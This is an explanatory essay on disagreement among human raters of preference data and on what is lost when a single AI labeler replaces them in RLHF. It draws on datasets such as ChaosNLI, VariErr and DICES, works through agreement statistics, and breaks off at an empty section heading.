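# Human rater disagreement, and what is lost when one AI labeler replaces many raters

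## From many raters to one AI labeler

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, computer programs that learned to write by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text. After that training alone, a model writes fluently but may still fail to answer the question, make things up or give dangerous advice. Developers therefore train it further on judgments about which of two answers is better. In the early systems, these judgments came from raters, people whom developers paid or recruited. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

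Human raters often disagree. Since 2022, developers have also used language models to make the judgments, which is faster and much cheaper. A single model gives one verdict, or a probability that is harder to interpret than it looks, instead of the range of opinions a group of people would have given. Whether losing that range matters depends on what it contained and whether anyone was using it.

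### How people's choices become training data

The model writes two answers to a prompt, which is whatever a user might type, and a rater picks the better one. The two answers and the label recording the rater's choice make up a preference pair. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

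Developers then use many thousands of preference pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above the score of the rejected one. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that one answer is chosen over the other. In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model replaces the raters during this step, so the assistant cannot learn anything from their labels that the reward model missed.

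The best-known example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and chose them with a screening test. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so one person's reading could produce a lot of training data. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, and the final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. On average, two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

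Much of the detail in raters' judgments is lost before the reward model is trained. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) that developers using such a scale have still reduced the ratings to a win or loss before training the reward model. When several raters have judged the same pair, the standard practice is to keep the majority label, the choice with the most votes.

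### Putting a model in the raters' place

An AI labeler replaces people in the comparison step, and the steps after it stay the same. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gave a language model the comparison task that crowdworkers had been doing, along with a written principle for choosing, such as an instruction to pick the answer that a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give. The researchers wrote 16 such principles and drew one at random for each comparison. People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness, while the model supplied about 183,000 comparisons of harmlessness, on which people's values arguably differ more.

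*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) tested replacing human raters entirely with an AI labeler. The researchers showed a general-purpose language model a text and two candidate responses and asked which was better, then asked again with the responses reversed, because their order affects the model's choice. They used the model's output to compute a soft label, a probability for each response, such as 0.6 and 0.4. They then trained one assistant on AI labels and another on human labels, and had people compare each with a baseline trained on neither. On summarization, people preferred the assistant trained on AI labels to the baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither gap was statistically significant, and on harmlessness the assistant trained on AI labels did better. They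 estimated that AI labeling costs less than a tenth as much as human labeling.

These results explain why the method spread, but they tell us little about disagreement. A win rate averages over evaluators and prompts, so two assistants can have the same win rate and still treat contested questions quite differently. The researchers also measured how often the labeler's choices matched those of human raters. For summarization, they used only examples where the human rater had been highly confident, which probably left few of the close calls where one would most expect people to disagree.

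AI labelers have not fully replaced human raters. According to Lambert, academic work finds that synthetic preference data performs comparably to human data, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when a developer does switch to an AI labeler, the preferences in the data come from the labeler's own training data and the principles its developer wrote, rather than from a sample of people.

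### Three items that divide people differently

Suppose 100 raters judge each of three invented preference pairs, and the first answer in each pair wins.

In Item A, a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. The first answer gives the correct year, 1989, and the second gives 1991. The raters split 95/5.

In item B, a user types an ambiguous request, "Tell me about Mercury." The first answer accurately describes the planet, and the second accurately describes the metal. The raters split 55/45 between them.

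Item C is a moral question. A user has an offer of a job abroad and an elderly father who needs daily care, and asks whether it would be wrong to leave. The first answer says that the duty to a parent comes first. The second says that the user may put their own life first. The raters split 60/40. Half of them live in country X, where the split is 85/15, and half in country Y, where it is 35/65. (Fifty people cannot split exactly 85/15, so treat the country figures as rounded: 43 of 50 in X and 17 of 50 in Y would do.)

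When each item is reduced to its majority label, the first answer is marked as better in all three. A reward model trained on these labels gets the claim that duty to a parent comes first in the same form as the claim that the Wall fell in 1989. The labels leave out both the five raters who got a date wrong and the 40 who hold a different view of family duty. They also leave out the fact that most raters in country Y chose the other answer.

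Real preference data contains items much like A and B. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two public datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). Raters disagreed about the winner, with at least one of them holding more than a slight preference, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One of the paper's examples closely resembles item B. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server; one answer introduces itself as a server, and the other acts as one by displaying a command line. Another prompt asks for a method from number theory, and the paper classifies that disagreement as an error, where item A would also belong.

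### Measuring a split

The full record of an item is its label distribution, the share of raters who chose each label. When there are only two labels, a single number p, the share who chose the first, is enough to describe it. Researchers summarize the distribution in several ways.

Variance is p(1−p). It is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split.

If a rater chooses one of two labels with probability p, the entropy of the vote is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), in bits. It measures how much one learns, on average, from one more rater's vote. It ranges from 0, when the vote is certain, to 1, when both labels are equally likely.

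Kappa corrects agreement for chance. Two raters who toss coins will agree half the time, so raw agreement makes a group look more united than it is. The general formula is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For a single item, observed agreement is the probability that two randomly drawn raters make the same choice, p² + (1−p)². Which answer appears first is arbitrary, so one half is a reasonable value for chance agreement. Kappa then simplifies to 1 − 4p(1−p), so for a single two-way item it carries the same information as the variance.

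| | Item A | Item B | Item C | C in country X | C in country Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label distribution | 95/5 | 55/45 | 60/40 | 85/15 | 35/65 |
| Majority label | first | first | first | first | second |
| Variance | 0.0475 | 0.2475 | 0.2400 | 0.1275 | 0.2275 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Two raters agree | 90.5% | 50.5% | 52% | 74.5% | 54.5% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

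All of these measures separate item A from the other two, but none does much to separate B from C, even though an ambiguous request and a moral conflict between two countries call for different responses from an assistant. Distinguishing them requires knowing who cast the votes. In item C, the variance within the two countries averages 0.1775, and the difference between the countries accounts for the remaining 0.0625, about a quarter of the total. If item B's raters split 55/45 in both countries, none of its variance comes from a difference between countries.

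A dataset's kappa depends on how chance agreement is estimated. Across the three items, two random raters agree 64% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.29 if chance agreement is one half. Many versions of kappa estimate chance agreement from how often each label occurs. The first answer took 70% of the 300 votes here, so chance agreement rises to 58% and kappa falls to 0.15. Zhang and colleagues report low values for MultiPref (0.268) and HelpSteer2 (0.389), but these are not directly comparable with the values in the table because they come from a version of kappa that penalises large differences of opinion more heavily than small ones.

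An average agreement rate also doesn't show how much agreement varies from item to item. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 73% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45 if every comparison is treated as a two-way choice. That 73% could come from a dataset in which every item split 84/16, or from one in which 55% of the items looked like A and 45% looked like B. In the second dataset, nearly half the labels are close to coin tosses.

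Few developers can afford 100 votes per item, and a small panel can easily confuse items A and C. With four raters, item C would look unanimous about 16% of the time, and item A would show at least one dissenter about 19% of the time. With one rater, no disagreement is visible, and item C receives the minority label 40% of the time.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about replacing raters with an AI labeler is easy to feel and harder to state. Put as an argument, it needs four premises:

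1. Disagreement among raters carries information beyond error.
2. Human labeling pipelines kept that information, or used it.
3. An AI labeler does not reproduce it.
4. Nobody can restore it cheaply once the raters have gone.

If all four hold, the switch to an AI labeler destroys something of value that developers used to have and cannot easily get back.

The first premise has the most support among researchers who study labeling. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes how the field first treated disagreement as noise to remove and now increasingly treats it as a signal to model. The premise requires only that a fair share of real disagreement looks more like item B or C than like item A, which is an example of plain error.

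The second premise, that past assistants benefited from disagreement among human raters, looks shaky. Ouyang and colleagues state that most of their comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, because of cost, and that repeat labels could have helped to show where contractors disagreed. The usual formula for the reward model also leaves little room for differences between people. Liu and colleagues explain that it assumes all raters share one set of preferences, so a dissenting vote counts as a random error. If the premise fails, the complaint against an AI labeler is much weaker, because the labeler still rules out a possible use of human votes but takes away nothing that past assistants actually benefited from.

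Whether the third premise is true depends on what a soft label means. The 0.6 and 0.4 that Lee and colleagues give as an example happen to match the 60/40 split of item C. If the labeler's probability tracked the share of people who would choose each answer, a developer could read the disagreement from the label, and the premise would be false. If the probability instead reflects the model's confidence in its own verdict, a match with the human split may be only a coincidence.

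The fourth premise depends on the word "cheaply". A developer could restore the information by hiring 100 raters for every item, but that would give up the savings that made AI labels attractive. The cheaper candidates are to prompt one model to answer as many different people, to poll several models, or to train a model on human votes to predict how people would split. If one of these works well enough, the loss is real but repairable, and a developer who accepts it has chosen to save money rather than repair it.

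## What disagreement can mean: mistakes, ambiguity, taste and contested values

Votes alone cannot show whether raters disagreed only because some of them made mistakes. Researchers also need to know whether the same raters would answer the same way again, and what reasons they would give. If mistakes were the only cause, an AI labeler that gave one verdict per item would lose nothing worth keeping.

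### Four reasons for a split vote

A mistake is a label that the rater would withdraw after looking again or learning a relevant fact. Item A, where five raters in a hundred got a date wrong, is an easy case. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder one. A text says that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and raters had to judge the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater decided that the text contradicts the claim because it mentions cents, not dollars. But a low minimum price doesn't rule out a maximum of $5, and the rater later withdrew the label. Two of the three colleagues who reviewed the label still thought it made sense.

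Some mistakes are consistent. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two raters judge the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The rater with medical knowledge always marks it true, and the other always marks it false.

Ambiguity means that the item or the instructions can be read in more than one way, as with "Tell me about Mercury" in item B. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that ambiguity in the text is a central source of disagreement. It is hardest to spot when raters fill in missing context without noticing. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes raters of toxic online comments who imagine different conversations around the same comment. A rater who assumes it is a reply to another toxic comment may let it pass. Raters can do this without feeling any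 doubt, so asking how confident they are would not expose the problem.

When raters differ in taste, they read the request the same way and agree on the facts, but they like different things. Suppose a user asks how vaccines work and gets two correct answers, one three sentences long and the other a page with headings. Some raters pick the long answer because they want the detail. Others pick it without reading to the end, because length looks like effort. Both groups cast the same vote, although the second group's choice is closer to a mistake than a matter of taste.

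In a dispute over values, as in item C, raters think the other answer is wrong, and learning more facts would not change their minds. Such a dispute can be hard to tell from ambiguity. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, consider raters who must separate religious opinion from factual statements. They expect these raters to split, partly by geography and background, over the sentence "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" Raters might differ because they hold different views of religion, or because nobody told them whether a stock phrase like "Bless them!" counts as religious opinion.

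The table shows what to expect in each case. It separates mistakes into slips and false beliefs because the two behave differently.

| Cause of the split | Same rater, asked again | Written reasons | Clearer request or instructions | More raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Label often changes | Reason is missing or does not support the label | Little change | A small minority remains |
| False belief | Same label | Reason contains the false belief | Helps if it supplies the fact | Split stays |
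| Ambiguity | Same label, or wavering | Raters describe different readings | Split shrinks | Split stays |
| Taste | Mostly the same label | Same reading, different likes | Split stays | Split stays |
| Contested values | Same label | Same reading, opposed principles | Split stays unless the rules dictate an answer | Split stays |

Adding raters is the least useful way to identify the cause of a split. It shows that the split doesn't just reflect which raters were chosen, but four of the five causes can produce a split that persists as more raters are added. Asking the same raters to label an item again is more informative. For example, two items might each divide 100 raters evenly, but on the first item 50 raters are sure of each label, while on the second all 100 are undecided and choose at random. The label distributions are identical, but a second round would distinguish the items, because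 the raters who are sure would always repeat their labels and the undecided raters would do so only half the time.

Chew and colleagues put this into a formula. The label that rater i gives item j on occasion t depends on several hidden quantities:

label ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the reading of the item that people share, δᵢⱼ is one rater's lasting departure from that reading, βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the rater's general habits, such as strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ is a momentary slip. If each rater labels each item once, δᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼₜ are indistinguishable, because both appear as one person's unusual vote on one item. If the same rater labels the item again, a lasting departure should recur and a slip usually should not.

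### How disagreement stopped being noise

Xu and Jurgens trace a family of older methods to a 1979 procedure by Dawid and Skene. The procedure assumes that each item has one true label, and it estimates those labels and each rater's error rate together. Under such a method, a rater with an unusual but defensible view looks unreliable.

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the assumption in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). *Seeing the Big through the Small*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), summarises their argument that disagreement is a signal, because labels carry people's interpretations and values. The best-known tests of this idea come from natural language inference, where raters read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Because the task seems to leave little room for differences of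 opinion, any lasting split is more striking, and the results bear more directly on ambiguity than on taste or values.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 raters per pair to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true. The researchers removed workers whose ratings hardly matched anyone else's, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If disagreement were noise, they reasoned, the ratings should scatter around a single point. They compared that model with one that allowed several clusters, testing both on ten held-back ratings per pair, and the extra clusters tended to predict those ratings better. Most pairs showed consensus around one answer, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster. In one of these, the answer depended on whether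 "swatting" something has to be forceful.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagreed only because they filled in missing context differently. They had people judge new examples as bare words, as sentences and with a full paragraph of context. Variance rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, raters broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but split into two groups after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. The researchers call this experiment exploratory because paragraphs take more effort to read and tired raters' answers vary more. Their measure of separate clusters, which fatigue should affect less, rose between words and sentences and then stayed about level. Extra context clearly did not reduce disagreement, but it is less clear that it increased it.

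Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels on each of 4,645 items and called the dataset ChaosNLI. About two thirds of the items came from two existing datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The researchers chose those items because only three of the five original raters had backed the majority label, so the items can't be used to estimate how common disagreement is. The other 1,532 items, from a related task about which event better explains a story, were not filtered this way. Their labels tended to be either close to agreement or close to an even split.

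A new group of raters also produced similar splits on ChaosNLI items. They supplied another 100 labels for each of 200 items drawn from each of the three sources. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the two groups were 0.04 to 0.07 apart on average, roughly what chance alone would produce between two samples of 100 from the same population. Guessing that the labels were equally common gave distances of 0.30 to 0.38.

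In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the current term, "human label variation", which covers genuine disagreement, subjectivity and items with several plausible answers. Plank argued that this variation affects the data, training and evaluation of models. The term leaves open how a researcher should decide whether a label that differs from the rest reflects such variation or is an error.

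### Letting raters mark their own mistakes

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built VariErr to make that decision. Four raters, all trained in linguistics, labeled 500 of the ChaosNLI items and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label on an item as an error if none of the raters who gave it still accepted their own explanations.

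By that standard, about 15% of the distinct labels were errors. Removing them lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Keeping only labels whose explanations at least two of the other three raters accepted lowered it to 1.28. An average of 1 would mean no variation, so removing the labels raters rejected on reconsideration eliminated roughly a third of the variation, and filtering by their colleagues' judgments eliminated more than 60%. Agreement, on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 with the first method and to 0.69 with the second.

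I would not read the larger reduction as a count of mistakes.

 

A majority vote among three colleagues can discard a sound minority reading along with the errors. Even the smaller reduction in disagreement may come partly from persuasion, since raters reread their own explanations next to everyone else's.

Chew and colleagues fitted their model to the same dataset using two definitions of error and got very different results. When they counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus, items accounted for about 80% of the variance that the model assigned to items, raters and labeling rounds, which suggests that some items are hard for everyone. When they counted a label as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it, differences between items almost vanished and differences between raters became large. The size of the differences between raters is uncertain because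 there were only four raters, but whether errors seem to come from hard items or inconsistent raters can evidently depend on who decides which labels are wrong.

Raters also differ from each other in lasting ways. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could tell which of the four raters in the VariErr data had produced a label and explanation, after reducing the influence of the item's content. The program was right 57% of the time from a single annotation and 96% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that is surely writing style, because the raters differed in how long their explanations were and how often they quoted the text, and a recognisable style doesn't prove a settled opinion. But they also used the labels differently, as one chose neutral most often and another chose contradiction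 most often. The same pattern was stronger in a second dataset, on whether two sentences paraphrase each other.

### The case for carelessness and bad guidelines

A sceptic could explain much of this more simply, as the result of crowd raters working fast for little money. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid 30 cents for 20 judgments, and the median ChaosNLI rater spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If people contradict themselves that often, disagreement between them may mean very little.

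We can calculate how much disagreement such inconsistency would produce. Suppose a task has two labels, every rater has a settled opinion, and each vote departs from that opinion by accident with probability e. A rater's two votes on the same item then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If that probability is 25%, e is about 15%, so raters who all agree would appear to split about 85/15. Accidental errors at that rate could explain many small minorities, but a lasting 60/40 split needs another cause.

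ChaosNLI gives a more direct check, because its designers expected careless work and screened for it. For the SNLI and MNLI items, about 40% of applicants failed an entry test, and the researchers blocked another 14% for poor performance on items with an obvious answer. The remaining raters got about 92% of the obvious items right. They still split 50/50 over whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", which an error rate of about 8% cannot explain.

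Part of the objection still stands, because slips are more likely on hard items and many people can make the same mistake. A trick question will split one crowd after another in the same proportions and still have one right answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports a similar case. Complement coercion occurs in sentences such as "she began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing action, perhaps reading or writing. Crowd raters disagreed about inferences from such sentences, and the researchers could not dismiss the disagreement as noise, although typically only one label was correct. A split that recurs with new raters is therefore evidence about how people read, but it may reflect a common error.

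Kraus and Kroll raise the separate problem of bad guidelines. They recommend practice rounds, short tasks and a small pilot study. Researchers can then ask whether each disagreement came from the design or from the raters' own judgment. For a task with an observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, they would treat any remaining disagreement as noise. For a task such as identifying sexist language, they expect reasonable people to differ however good the instructions are.

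Stricter rules can also make raters agree on labels that are of little use. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by level of violence and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters learned to apply the rules consistently, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have considered the two shows similarly violent.

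On this evidence, the sceptic is right about a substantial part of the disagreement, but not all of it. It is uncertain how far the proportions carry over to AI assistants, because judging two long answers leaves more room for taste and values than judging two sentences, and also more room for mistakes from skimming.

### How much a few labels can show

All of these tests need several labels per item, and small panels give a poor estimate of how people divide. If a share p of the population would choose the first of two labels, the probability that exactly k of n raters choose it is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters from n. For five raters, this gives the following results.

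| Population | Panel splits 5-0 | Panel splits 4-1 | Panel splits 3-2 | Panel's majority label is the minority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 6.25% | 31.25% | 62.5% | – |
| 60/40 | 8.8% | 33.6% | 57.6% | 31.7% |
| 80/20 | 32.8% | 41.6% | 25.6% | 5.8% |
| 95/5 | 77.4% | 20.4% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

With five raters, an item that divides people evenly gets a unanimous vote one time in 16, while an item that divides them 80/20 gets a 3-2 vote about a quarter of the time. A 3-2 vote is only about 2.4 times as likely on an evenly divided item as on an 80/20 one. If a dataset has three times as many 80/20 items as evenly divided ones, most of the 3-2 votes from these two groups will come from the 80/20 items.

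ChaosNLI shows the same problem in real data. When Nie and colleagues replaced the original five labels per item with 100 new ones, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one item, three of the five original raters said that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters said that this does not follow. If 93% of all raters held that second view, five raters chosen at random would produce the original result only about 0.3% of the time. A few such accidents are likely among many thousands of items, though the two groups may also have applied different standards.

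Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how closely small panels matched the distribution of labels from 100 raters on 341 MNLI items. They calculated the share of votes that would have to change for the two distributions to match. This share averaged 44% for a single label, and about 30% for the five original labels and for the labels from VariErr's four linguists. It was 35% for a guess that all three labels were equally common, so the small panels did only slightly better than a guess made without any votes. The comparison puts the original labels at a disadvantage, because items were selected for ChaosNLI based on how those five votes were split.

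On average, the variance calculated from n labels is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance, or zero with one label, half the true value with two, and four fifths with five. Most of MNLI's 433,000 items have only one label, so we can't tell from the labels how much raters would disagree about those items.

Because the formula gives the size of the shortfall, a developer can estimate how much disagreement the whole dataset contains by getting labels from two different raters on each of many items and doubling the measured variance. Finding out which items divide people takes far more votes per item. For an evenly divided item, the standard error of the measured share is 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100.

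## Disagreement that follows culture, politics and identity

Two different populations could produce the 60/40 split on item C. In one, everyone feels torn about the job abroad and the elderly father, and each person, whatever their country, would side with the parent six times out of ten. In the other, nobody feels torn, but the societies disagree, because most people in country X side with the parent and most people in country Y do not.

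### Why the total cannot tell them apart

Each rater has some probability q of choosing the first answer, which is 0.6 for a rater who is torn and 0 or 1 for a rater with a settled view. If each rater votes only once, the total can be used to estimate only the average q. That average is 0.6 both when every rater is torn and when 60% are settled on the first answer and 40% on the second.

The variance of the votes does have separate parts, which extra data can reveal:

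p(1 − p) = hesitation within each person + lasting differences within groups + differences between groups

The first term is the average of q(1 − q), and the other two add up to the variance of q. Item C's within-country variance could come from raters who hesitate or from raters in the same country who firmly disagree. Asking the same raters to label the item again would distinguish the two, because if the variance came entirely from hesitation, they would repeat their first label only about 64.5% of the time.

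To find the difference between countries, a developer has to record where each rater lives and recruit enough raters in each country. With 50 raters per country, chance alone typically produces a gap of around 10 percentage points, so the 50-point gap in item C is clearly more than chance. With only three per country, chance typically produces a gap of around 40 points, and the gap in item C could easily be an accident.

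A real survey shows the same pattern as item C. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 poll that asked young Malaysians whether to keep privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups or treat all races and religions equally. Respondents split 49/48 overall, but 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment.

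### Datasets that record who voted

Four public datasets include enough information about their raters to look for such patterns. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people judge conversations in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked people in eight regions of the world how offensive they found social media comments. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants write their own prompts, often about values or controversies, and score the replies of up to four language models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the Community Alignment dataset by asking people to choose the best of four answers.

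| Dataset | Material | Raters | Where they come from | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 | US and India | 60–70 |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 (104 after quality checks) | US | all of them |
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments | 4,309 | 21 countries | about 24 |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | born in 75 countries | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

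One DICES conversation is similar to item C. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 raters (59%) judged the conversation unsafe, including 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters. The researchers suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the reference because of the history of racial violence against Black Americans. That is plausible, but the numbers alone are weak evidence for it, because chance would produce a gap this wide on a few percent of conversations, perhaps a dozen of the 350, and the researchers chose this one as an illustration.

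Judgments can also differ by occupation. In DICES-350, a trust and safety expert's label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

### Agreement within groups and between them

A more systematic test compares how often raters agree with members of their own group with how often they agree with outsiders. On item C, two raters from country X agree 74.5% of the time, two from country Y agree 54.5% of the time, and a rater from X agrees with a rater from Y 39.5% of the time. If item B splits 55/45 in both countries, all three rates are 50.5%.

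*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) turns this comparison into a single number for a whole dataset. It measures agreement within a group using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters and missing labels. It then divides this by agreement with outsiders, measured similarly on pairs with one rater from each side. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that the group has a shared outlook of its own. A ratio below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, which suggests that the category lumps together people who differ in some other way.

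To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters while leaving each rater's votes unchanged. They recalculate the ratio after each shuffle and count how often a random group produces one as extreme as the real one.

In DICES-350, neither age nor gender alone produced a significant ratio, but combining race and gender did. White men had a ratio of 1.26, partly because they called nearly three conversations safe for every one they called unsafe, and Asian women had a ratio of 0.54. Each group had only nine members. Of the two ratios, only the one for White men remained significant after a correction for running many tests.

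In D3CODE, six of the eight regions had ratios of within-region to cross-region agreement significantly above 1, with Sub-Saharan Africa highest at 1.36. Agreement was low everywhere, at 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between a region and the rest, partly because Davani and colleagues chose half their comments from those most likely to divide people. They also list comments that the majority in four regions called "offensive" and the majority in the other four called "not offensive". In one, the commenter asks whether growing public support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law". Such splits can also arise by chance. With about three raters per region, the regional majority on an evenly divided comment is a coin toss, and eight coin tosses split four to four 27% of the time.

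D3CODE also let raters say they didn't understand a comment. Although every comment was in English, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this option about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the Sinosphere, the region that includes China. The researchers removed these responses before comparing the groups. If raters in some regions are more willing to admit confusion, the remaining labels from other regions contain more guesses, and part of an apparent cultural difference may come from those guesses.

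### Differences that the answers must allow

Raters who choose between answers can express a difference in preference only if the answers differ in that way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both replies are secular, raters cannot express a preference for the religious one.

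To find out how often that happens, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in total. For each prompt, participants saw one model's default answer and three answers that the researchers had chosen to represent opposite values and a balance between them. The main analysis used two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of four answers from the same model fell on the traditional side, or none fell on the security side.

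To get more varied answers, they asked one model to write four at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer from 30% to 53%. They used this method to write most of the opening answers in Community Alignment. A near-unanimous vote in an older preference dataset may therefore mean that raters agreed, or only that the answers were alike.

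PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same item and the dataset contains almost no label distributions. Kirk and colleagues partly got around this by searching for prompts with the same meaning. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked some version of "Does God exist?", and their preferences among the replies still differed.

In a small 2026 release, Chua and colleagues question whether raters should be forced to choose one answer. They had 20 Malaysians judge each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers won majority support, and the researchers argue that keeping only the winner hides valid alternatives. For instance, a question about the year of independence has two defensible answers: 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia.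 The 79% figure is not evidence of distinct cultural outlooks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would produce two or more majority-backed answers on about 80% of prompts. The study does show that people who seem to disagree in a forced choice may find both answers acceptable.

### What demographic categories leave unexplained

Country accounts for about a quarter of the variance in item C, but demographic categories usually explain much less in these datasets. In D3CODE, two North American raters disagreed about 86% as often as chance would predict, compared with about 89% for a North American and someone from another region. Knowing that two people live in the same region therefore helps very little in predicting whether they will agree on a given comment.

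Values may divide people more sharply than geography. Davani and colleagues also sorted their raters into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The ratios for these clusters ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, so one cluster was more distinctive than any region, while others had no shared outlook on offensiveness. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a wide spread of preferences within every country they surveyed, with most people near the middle of both scales.

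Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the safety ratings of 252 DICES raters. The rater and the conversation together accounted for about 59% of the variance, and adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to only 60%. Group membership can still matter despite the small increase, because each rater's own ratings already reflect whatever that rater shares with a group. The demographic categories and collection phase by themselves accounted for 28 to 30%. Demographics alone must explain less than that, because collection phase made the largest difference to the ratings and the last phase used new conversations.

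Differences between groups of raters also depend on the task. In the studies that Xu and Jurgens survey, raters' political and racial attitudes were associated with how they judged toxic language, including how they treated African American English. Demographic categories did not consistently explain labels for tasks such as judging word similarity or sentiment.

### Stereotypes, and whom the majority overrules

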